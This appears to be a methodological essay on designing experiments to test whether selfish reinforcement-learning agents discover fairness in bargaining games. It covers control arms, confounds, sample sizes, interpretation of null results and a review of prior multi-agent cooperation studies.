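Every menu contains 30, 50 and 60, and values close to both selfish extremes, so agents can behave as any of the hypotheses predicts whichever menu they get. If their usual division moves from 40 to 50 to 60 as the menu changes, they are choosing the middle option. If it stays at 50, they can't be choosing it because it is in the middle.

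The main measure should be the percentage of deals that are equal splits, not the average share. A proposer that picks at random from these menus gives A an average of 48, 54 or 59, so random behaviour could be mistaken for equality or for Nash bargaining.

### The control arms

An arm is one version of the experiment. The clean arm follows all seven steps, and each of the others differs from it in one planned way.

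The positive control plants fairness in the reward to check that the experiment would detect it. A convenient way is the guilt penalty from Fehr and Schmidt's formula. An agent that keeps $x$ units, with $x$ above 50, is ahead by $2x - 100$, so its reward is

$$x - \beta(2x - 100)$$

Each unit an agent takes beyond half adds $1 - 2\beta$ points, which is negative when $\beta$ is above 0.5. With $\beta = 0.6$, the agent loses 0.2 points per extra unit, so both A and B should propose 50. If they don't, something is wrong with the training or the measure.

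The experiment should include a second positive control, for proportional shares, because a setup tuned to find equality might miss other kinds of fairness. In this control, the reward subtracts 1.2 points for each unit an agent keeps beyond what it produced, so A does best by keeping 30 units and B by keeping 70.

Zhang and colleagues' bonus for equal payoffs is another ready-made positive control. It would work better here than in their own game, where most offers were equal even without the bonus and refusals also earned it. In the 100-unit game, a refusal leaves A with 20 and B with nothing, so only actual equal splits would earn the bonus.

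In the negative control, the proposer divides the same 100 units, and saved copies of responders from a clean run accept or refuse its offers, but the units it gives up go to nobody. The display of the other side's earnings stays at zero. If proposers still give up half, they are avoiding refusals or following a habit, since nobody benefits. The saved responders should come from successive stages of training, so that the proposer faces roughly the same changing odds of refusal as in the clean arm. The match isn't perfect, because the saved responders can't react to this particular proposer.

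A proposer rewarded only with its own points has no obvious reason to behave differently in the two arms, so a clear difference would be one of the most interesting possible results.

### Restoring one confound at a time

The remaining arms put confounds back deliberately, so that the experimenter can measure how much each contributes instead of guessing.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with separate networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each only with its own points. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate. When they trained only against another learner, or were told who their partner was, they learned to defect. Cooperation therefore depended on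 having varied partners and having to work out what each was like, so the mix of training partners belongs in the written plan along with the payoffs.

For the 100-unit game, five restored arms cover the main suspects:

| Restored confound | Change | Clean arm to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Identical players | Both produced 50 and have no outside option | Counteroffers allowed |
| Short menu | The responder can get only 30, 50 or 80 | Single offer |
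| Visible thresholds | The proposer sees the lowest offer the responder would have accepted last time | Single offer |
| Fixed pairs | The same two agents always meet and remember the last round | Single offer |
| Coupled training | One network plays both sides and learns from both players' points | Single offer |

An experiment with identical players needs the version with counteroffers, because a selfish proposer making a single offer would take nearly everything even from an identical partner. With counteroffers, the prediction for selfish players moves from about 60 to about 50.

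Coupled training favours reaching a deal but doesn't favour any particular division, so the network's offers may end up scattered over the menu and have an average that just happens to look fair.

Some confounds may have an effect only in combination. Zheng and colleagues' agents had identical payoffs, a short menu, visible thresholds and a fixed partner, and it isn't clear that any one of these would have been enough to produce equal splits. One more arm should therefore restore all four together, which comes close to replicating the published experiment. If this arm produces equal splits and none of the arms that restore a single feature does, a combination of features explains the result.

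### How many runs?

The sample size should be the number of runs, not the number of agents or games, because the ten agents in a run learn from one another. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, and researchers have often used too few. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example in which two algorithms with the same true performance looked significantly different after five runs each (p = 0.031).

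For paired runs, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the approximation

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per arm, $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. The guide suggests a pilot of about ten runs to estimate $s$.

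In this experiment $s$ will probably be large, since a population that settles on one division may make nearly all its deals equal or nearly none. Suppose $s$ is 45 percentage points and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 30 points. Each arm then needs 8 × (45/30)² = 18 runs. But comparing five restored arms with clean ones gives five chances of a false alarm. A common correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons the level falls to 1%, the factor of 8 rises to about 12, and each arm needs 27 runs.

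There are 13 arms:

- three clean arms with single offers, one for each menu
- one clean arm with counteroffers
- one negative control
- two positive controls
- five arms that each restore one confound
- one arm that restores four confounds together

At 27 runs each that makes 351 runs, or 3,510 agents, most of them with very small networks.

Pairing runs is the easiest way to reduce how many are needed. Each run in one arm has a partner in every other arm with the same learning settings and sequence of payoffs, apart from whatever the arm changes on purpose. The agents' exploration needs a separate stream of random numbers, or one extra random choice by an agent would shift all the payoffs after it. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. Training can magnify tiny differences, though, so the correlation may be lower, and the pilot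 should measure it.

The experimenter can also use fewer runs in some arms. The positive controls should produce equal or proportional splits almost every time. The restored arms mainly test whether a confound could explain a published result as large as Zheng and colleagues' 85%, so they need enough runs to detect only big differences. For a difference of 60 points the formula gives 7 runs, but 10 is safer because the approximation is poor for small samples. Using 10 runs in each of these eight arms, and keeping 27 in each of the clean arms and the negative control, cuts the total from 351 to 215. However, the experimenter could then miss a confound in the restored arms that adds only 20 or 30 points.

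#### A saving that can backfire

Medical researchers often use a factorial design, which switches several features on and off in combination, to reduce the number of participants they need. *Optimizing the Context of Support to Improve Outcomes of Internet-Based Self-help* describes a planned trial of all 16 combinations of four kinds of support for people with depressive symptoms. Half the participants have each feature, so everyone counts towards the estimate of every feature's effect.

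Averaging each confound's effect over every combination of the others would be a poor way to start. Suppose each of four confounds can produce equal splits by itself. When a given confound is on, all eight combinations of the other three produce equal splits. When it is off, seven of the eight still do, because at least one other confound is on. The confound then seems to add only 12.5 percentage points to the rate of equal splits, although it adds 100 when the others are off.

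The factorial design becomes useful if none of the single restorations has much effect but the four together do. Running all 16 combinations four times each would take 64 runs and could reveal which pair of confounds is responsible. With more confounds, the experimenter can run half the combinations. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features of audit* tested six changes to clinical feedback in 32 of 64 combinations, on the assumption that interactions among four or more changes were negligible.

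### Published studies against the checklist

The table shows how far existing work is from the clean arm, using five studies as examples. It leaves out the step of training separate learners because all five studies did this.

| Study | Reward only from own points | Unequal players | Choices | Tests beyond training | What the positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No | Three offers, with half in the middle | None | Patient selfish agents can settle on the middle offer |
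| Zhang and colleagues | Only with the bonus weight at zero | No | The same three offers | None | A reward for equality makes offers more equal |
| Hughes and colleagues | Only in the baseline | No | Free movement in a grid | Simulated dictator game | Planted envy and guilt help groups cooperate |
| *Fairness over Equality* | Only in the baseline | Yes | Free movement in a grid | None | Adjusted fairness rewards help unequal agents cooperate |
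| Weis and colleagues | Yes | No | Cooperate or defect | Chosen fixed strategies | Varied partners can make cooperation pay |

None of the five studies combined unequal players, a reward based only on each agent's own points, and a test with strangers. The baseline agents in *Fairness over Equality* come closest, and they mostly failed to cooperate. This is only weak evidence against discovered fairness, because the study used those agents for comparison and wasn't designed to make fairness as likely as possible to emerge.

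### What a positive result would mean

If the clean arms produce mostly 50/50 splits under all three menus and both procedures, the designer's choices would be a much less likely explanation, but the agents could still have found a useful strategy rather than a moral concept.

Weis and colleagues' agents show how such a strategy can arise. An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted, because the partner can steer it into cooperating while keeping the larger share. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. They then trained two extortionists against each other, and each pushed the other into cooperating more. This cooperation came from each agent trying to exploit the other, even though it looks like mutual goodwill.

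Learning can also get stuck. Once proposers stop making low offers, responders get no practice in accepting them and may keep refusing them by habit, although accepting would earn more. The proposers then have to keep offering 50. The same process could hold a population at 40 or 60, and *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* shows that identical learners can settle on unequal divisions. So it matters whether populations with different settings keep arriving at 50 or get stuck at many different offers, including 50.

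Tests after training help to narrow down why agents split equally. If they split equally with strangers but take everything when they can tell that their partner is unable to refuse, the equal split was a way of getting deals. If they leave half even then, and also share in an unfamiliar game after practising it alone, they have something more like a disposition to divide equally. If they share less in the negative control, that would suggest that their sharing depends on whether someone receives the other half. These results would not establish that the agents have a concept of fairness, which requires evidence from inside the network.

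A result of 30 would be more surprising than 50, since none of the selfish accounts predicts it. But selfish agents still have to coordinate on some division, and they could use any visible number to do so. To check for this, the experimenter could replace the contributions with two random numbers that add up to 100. If A's share follows those numbers just as closely, the agents have adopted a convention, and contribution has no special meaning for them.

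### Is the test too bare?

An obvious objection is that the experiment is unlike social life, where people know each other, talk, gossip, remember who helped them, and learn what is fair from parents and neighbours. If fairness is a response to these conditions, removing them may prevent it from appearing.

This is partly right, and it limits what we can conclude from the clean arm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends that anyone using a simulator write a scope statement listing what the simulator doesn't model. For this experiment, the list would include language, kinship, friendship and upbringing. If the clean arm produces no fairness, we can conclude that agents seeking their own points didn't discover it without those things, but we would have little evidence about whether a richer society of artificial agents would.

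If agents share in a richer world, nobody can tell which of its features made them share, so being more lifelike does not in itself make that world a better test. Starting with the bare version lets the experimenter add features one at a time, perhaps beginning with a reputation system that records both sides' behaviour without rating it as good or bad.

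## Making a null result informative

Suppose the clean arms finish and no population divides anything evenly. This is a null result, an experiment that does not find the effect it looked for. It would be tempting to conclude that artificial agents don't discover fairness. But an experiment can also come up empty because the agents trained too briefly, or because they had no memory of who had treated them well. Each rival explanation has a check that can rule it out:

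| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Too little training, or the wrong amount of exploration | Train ten times as long, and repeat with less exploration and with more |
| A network that is too small or has no memory | Train the same network to copy a hand-written fair policy |
| A world where fairness never pays | Put hand-written fair agents into it and compare their earnings with those of selfish ones |
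| A measure that misses fairness | Apply it to agents with fairness planted in their reward |
| A learning algorithm that can't reach the solution | Start agents at the fair solution to see whether they stay, and train others from scratch with a different kind of algorithm |

Both higher and lower exploration rates need testing, because more exploration is not always better. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports 100 runs at each combination of exploration rate and learning rate. When both rates were low, the agents usually learned to cooperate. When they chose the less promising action 20% of the time, they never learned to cooperate, because win-stay, lose-shift stops being a stable solution once partners make that many random moves. Cooperation also required optimistic starting estimates, higher than constant defection would justify. By contrast,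 Goll and colleagues' memoryless agents had long cooperative spells only when their estimates started low.

The two players in that experiment shared one table of estimates, so it isn't a clean test of separate agents. But a researcher who had tried only the 20% setting would have seen no cooperation in 100 runs, a very convincing null result.

### Two learners that never found tit-for-tat

The best-studied example concerns conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with partners who cooperate and defecting against those who don't. Researchers have had years to find out why the early experiments failed, although conditional cooperation isn't the same as fairness.

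Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 1 point per round, and mutual defection earned 0. An agent that defected on a cooperator earned more than 1, and the cooperator lost one and a half times that amount. The game had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent could see both players' last moves, and every game started as if both had just cooperated.

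The agents learned to defect. They cooperated reliably only when the reward for defecting was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma.

Several rival explanations don't apply here. Conditional cooperation was well rewarded, since two agents that cooperate until the other defects would earn about 20 points each per game. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 2, an agent that always defects against such a partner earns only 2 points, all in the first round. The policies were also large enough to represent tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation rates are also hard to mismeasure. The main remaining explanation is the learning process itself.

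*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* contains a simple explanation for this kind of failure. Suppose cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Let $p$ be the chance that the partner cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and $q$ the chance that it cooperates after the agent has defected. Each extra act of cooperation costs the agent $c$ and brings back $b(p-q)$ on average, so it pays only if

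$$p - q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If $b$ is twice $c$, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, by over 50 percentage points. But an untrained partner typically cooperates about half the time whatever the agent does, so $p-q$ is close to zero. Both agents therefore learn to cooperate less, and neither becomes a partner with whom cooperation would be worthwhile.

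### When the control worked and the null was still empty

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained selfish agents in two larger games, with 100 runs of Coins and 18 of a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin in Coins and to try to score in Pong. The study also had a kind of positive control, since agents trained on the sum of both players' points learned to leave each other's coins alone. Those agents averaged 68 points in Coins when playing each other, compared with 2 for the selfish ones.

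This apparent confirmation adds almost nothing to the earlier result, because the agents in these games reacted only to what was on the screen and had no memory of past behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich themselves point out that selfish agents can't maintain cooperation under those conditions, since they can't tell whether their partner has been cooperating. The agents with shared rewards, which served as the control, succeeded without memory because they cooperated with everyone. The selfish agents couldn't have found conditional cooperation however long they trained.

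In another experiment in the study, Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote a conditional cooperator by hand. It tracked how much its partner had gained by not cooperating, and when the total passed a limit, it played selfishly for long enough to cancel the gain. A new selfish learner paired with this program in Coins learned to cooperate, whereas one paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. This narrows down the problem, because it shows that ordinary learners could respond to reciprocity even though two of them training together didn't develop it.

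### Learning methods that did find cooperation

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that ordinary learners defected even when the program calculated the effect of every policy change exactly, so noisy estimates couldn't explain the defection. They proposed a different learning rule, LOLA.

An ordinary learner adjusts its own policy $\theta_1$ to increase its expected reward $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, treating its partner's policy $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

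$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that it expects its partner to make in the next learning step. Becoming more reciprocal may earn an agent nothing today, but it gives the partner a reason to cooperate more after its next update. The LOLA rule counts that future benefit and the ordinary rule doesn't.

In their version of the game, mutual cooperation paid −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The results come from 50 training runs:

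| Learning rule | Play matching tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, exact calculation | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact calculation | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary, estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Ordinary learners scored 20%, but their average reward was lower than the roughly −1.8 they would have received if one pair in five had cooperated. So the measure apparently gives some credit to agents that simply defect.

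Foerster and colleagues also used Coins, but with networks that had memory. Ordinary learners still picked up coins of both colours, so memory alone wasn't enough. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

Weis and colleagues later got cooperation without any such rule, in the experiment with varied partners described earlier. Each learner was a small recurrent network that could remember the whole game. In half its games, it played against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Cooperation emerged across ten seeds with two algorithms. One of them, A2C, is a standard policy-gradient method, from the same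 family as the algorithm that had failed.

In a separate experiment with five seeds, Weis and colleagues paired A2C agents that had already learned to extort others. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into defection. An experimenter who checks only the final policies could record a null result for agents that had cooperated earlier in training.

Even an ordinary learning rule can succeed under the right conditions. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* describes a population of 2,500 selfish agents that remember only their partner's last move. The agents ended up always defecting when they all had a learning rate of 0.2, but adopted a forgiving version of tit-for-tat when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average. The slow learners still had some of their original reciprocity after the fast ones had lost theirs,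 so the population could rebuild cooperation. Adding a little noise to the learning also produced cooperation in a population with equal rates, but not in an isolated pair.

That study also shows why starting agents at the solution is a useful check. The forgiving strategy is an equilibrium whether the agents in a population have equal or varied learning rates. But in 500 simulated disturbances of each type of population, those with equal rates never recovered, while those with varied rates always did. An algorithm can therefore fail to keep agents at a solution that would reward everyone.

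The early null result reflected the learning method, specifically the use of two similar learners training only against each other. Few experimenters would have considered agents learning at the same speed as a possible reason for the failure.

### Did the designers supply the answer?

A successful method may itself contain the answer, so these later results need the same scrutiny as any other positive result.

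LOLA doesn't reward an agent for its partner's points, and unlike in coupled training, the agents have separate policies, each updated to raise only its own reward. But the designers built in the fact that the partner is learning, the partner's learning rule and, in the main version, the partner's exact policy. Each agent's update also uses the partner's payoffs to predict how the partner will change. *COLA* (2022) points out that this prediction is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, since each models the other as an ordinary learner.

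The agents' behaviour fits self-interest. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent used its influence to come out ahead, averaging −1.28 per round while its partner averaged −1.54. I think LOLA is good evidence that reciprocity can serve a selfish agent, but weak evidence that agents would discover this without help. Aghajohari and colleagues gave their agents more help, because the agents cooperated fully with themselves only after training that amounted to sharing rewards.

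A different concern is that some of the random partners in Weis and colleagues' experiment reciprocated by chance, without having learned to. The experiment's payoffs make $c/b$ equal to one half. If a partner reacts only to the learner's last move, with $p$ and $q$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, it has a one in eight chance of being a strong reciprocator, with $p-q$ above one half. The population with varied learning rates also started from random strategies with the same $c/b$, so about one in eight of its agents were strong reciprocators before any learning.

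Drawing partners at random doesn't favour reciprocity, however, because it produces partners that punish cooperation as often as partners that reward it. A learner that cooperated with everyone in this pool would lose out. The pool therefore meets the standard suggested earlier for simulated worlds, that they may make a solution useful but shouldn't favour it over the alternatives.

To find out whether the learners needed examples of reciprocity, an experimenter could replace the pool with partners that cooperate at different fixed rates whatever the learner does. If the learners still came to cooperate with each other, they would have invented reciprocity themselves. Similarly, in a bargaining experiment that tests whether adding varied responders turns a null result into even splits, the responders' minimum demands should be spread over the whole range, with no cluster at half.

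Weis and colleagues' other algorithm had trained on 200,000 recorded games between random strategies before it played its first game. When the experimenters removed the varied partners, they also removed those recordings, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The A2C result doesn't have this problem.

### How rare could fairness be?

Suppose that fairness emerges in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ runs all fail to show it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

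$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 30 runs produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 runs, that limit falls to about 1%. The approximation is rough for only 10 runs, where the exact upper limit is 26%.

Whether 30 runs are enough depends on the claim being tested. If fairness emerged in half of all populations, the probability of even five failures in a row would be about 3%. Thirty failures are therefore overwhelming evidence against the claim that most populations become fair, but only weak evidence against the claim that one in fifty does.

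Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the fairness measure recognises only a fraction $d$ of the populations that become fair, the limit rises to about $3/(nd)$. With a measure that misses half of them, 30 runs with no detected fairness are consistent with a true rate as high as 20%.

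The number of worlds matters as well as the number of runs. Suppose an experimenter does 300 runs, with ten seeds in each of 30 randomly drawn worlds. If fairness depends mostly on the world, the ten runs in each world will tend to give the same result. The experiment could then easily miss a kind of world that makes up 5% or 10% of the range. Drawing a new world for every run avoids this.

### Showing that a difference is small

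The rule above works only when there are no successes. Often both the clean arm and the negative control produce some equal splits, and the question is whether the clean arm produces more. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't answer this, because a small or noisy experiment can miss even a large difference.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is no effect. Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth caring about, say 10 percentage points in the rate of equal splits. Afterward, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the arms. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, the data rule out any difference that matters, at the usual 5% level. An interval from −3 to +7 would therefore show that the arms are equivalent for this purpose, while one from −12 to +16 would be inconclusive.

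The margin has to go into the written plan. Otherwise someone who gets an interval from −12 to +16 points could decide afterwards that only differences above 20 matter.

Showing that an effect is absent can take many more runs than finding a large one. For paired runs whose differences have a standard deviation $s$, an experiment with margin $\Delta$ needs about

$$n \approx 8.6\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

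runs per arm to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is truly no difference. With the standard deviation of 45 points assumed earlier and a margin of 10, that is 174 runs per arm. The 27 runs planned for each clean arm would be enough only for a margin of about 25 points. If nearly every population in both arms behaves selfishly, though, the results will vary much less. With a standard deviation of 15 points, about 20 runs would do.

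### How much should a null result change anyone's mind?

This depends on how likely the experiment was to find fairness if the hypothesis was true. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that fairness is natural, in the sense that agents like these tend to discover it. Suppose also that the experiment reports fairness 5% of the time even when the hypothesis is false. If it would detect natural fairness with probability $D$, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that should remain after a null result:

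$$\frac{0.5\,(1-D)}{0.5\,(1-D) + 0.5 \times 0.95}$$

| Chance of detecting natural fairness | Confidence after a null result | Confidence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 95% |

A weak experiment can be quite persuasive if it finds an effect, but a null result from it is nearly worthless. If the experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, a null result lowers confidence that the effect exists only from 50% to 42%.

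Repeating a weak experiment helps if each attempt has its own chance of success. Eight independent null results, each from an experiment with a 30% chance of detecting the effect, would bring confidence in the effect down to 8%. But if all eight use an algorithm that can't reach the solution, the last seven add almost nothing. Ordinary learners repeatedly failed in the prisoner's dilemma, and Foerster and colleagues noted that their result agreed with earlier work. The results agreed because the studies shared an obstacle, which more repetitions could not have revealed.

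#### What the positive control can estimate

The positive control with fairness planted in the reward is used to estimate the detection rate. If the experiment detects the planted fairness in nine runs out of ten, the estimate is 90%. But a control this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even if all ten runs succeed, the true rate could be as low as 74%, by the same reasoning as for zero successes. At that rate, a null result would leave 21% confidence in natural fairness instead of nearly none.

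A larger problem is that planted fairness is easier to learn than fairness agents must discover. An agent receives a guilt penalty as soon as it takes too much, and Hughes and colleagues' penalties helped only because they were immediate. The memoryless Coins agents show the problem more clearly, since they could learn the planted solution but had no way to learn the one being tested for.

An experiment detects natural fairness only if a population finds it during training and the measure then recognises it. Suppose the measure recognises 95% of fair populations, but only 30% of populations would find fairness during training even if it is natural. The experiment then detects natural fairness 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of the time. Someone who relied on the positive control alone would calculate that a null result leaves 5% confidence that fairness is natural, when the correct figure is 43%.

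The experimenter can get a more realistic estimate by making the planted solution harder to find. One version delays the penalty until the end of the episode. Another leaves the reward unchanged and gives a proposer scripted partners that remember its earlier offers and refuse to deal with it after an unequal one, so it has to learn from their reactions that equal offers earn more reward. If agents find fairness in the easy control but not in these harder ones, a null result in the clean arm is stronger evidence about the difficulty of learning than about fairness.

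### How far a null result reaches

If the experimenter draws worlds at random from published ranges, a null result applies to those ranges. Nobody can draw learning algorithms at random from all possible ones, let alone minds. The best substitute is to use several algorithms that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as Q-learning, policy gradient and evolutionary search. New methods also keep appearing. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still treats sustaining cooperation when an agent learns only from its own reward as its central problem, and its solution is to have the agent predict what its partner will do.

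Scale also limits the conclusion, because many of the agents in these experiments are tiny, and some consist of only a few numbers. An experimenter can repeat the clean arm with networks ten and a hundred times larger and correspondingly more training. If the rate of fair populations stays at zero, size becomes a less likely explanation. If it rises from 0% to 2% and then to 9%, the original null result was mostly due to the networks being small.

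Nor does selfish behaviour rule out a concept of fairness. That question stays open until someone has looked inside the network.

Suppose an experimenter runs each of three algorithms 100 times, with a new random world for every run, and finds no fair populations. If the measure recognises at least 74% of fair populations, the limit for each algorithm is about 3/(100 × 0.74), or 4%. The experimenter could reasonably report that, in worlds like these and at this scale, no more than about 4% of populations trained with any of the three algorithms become fair. That would count heavily against the claim that nearly any learner discovers fairness, but some artificial minds might still do so.
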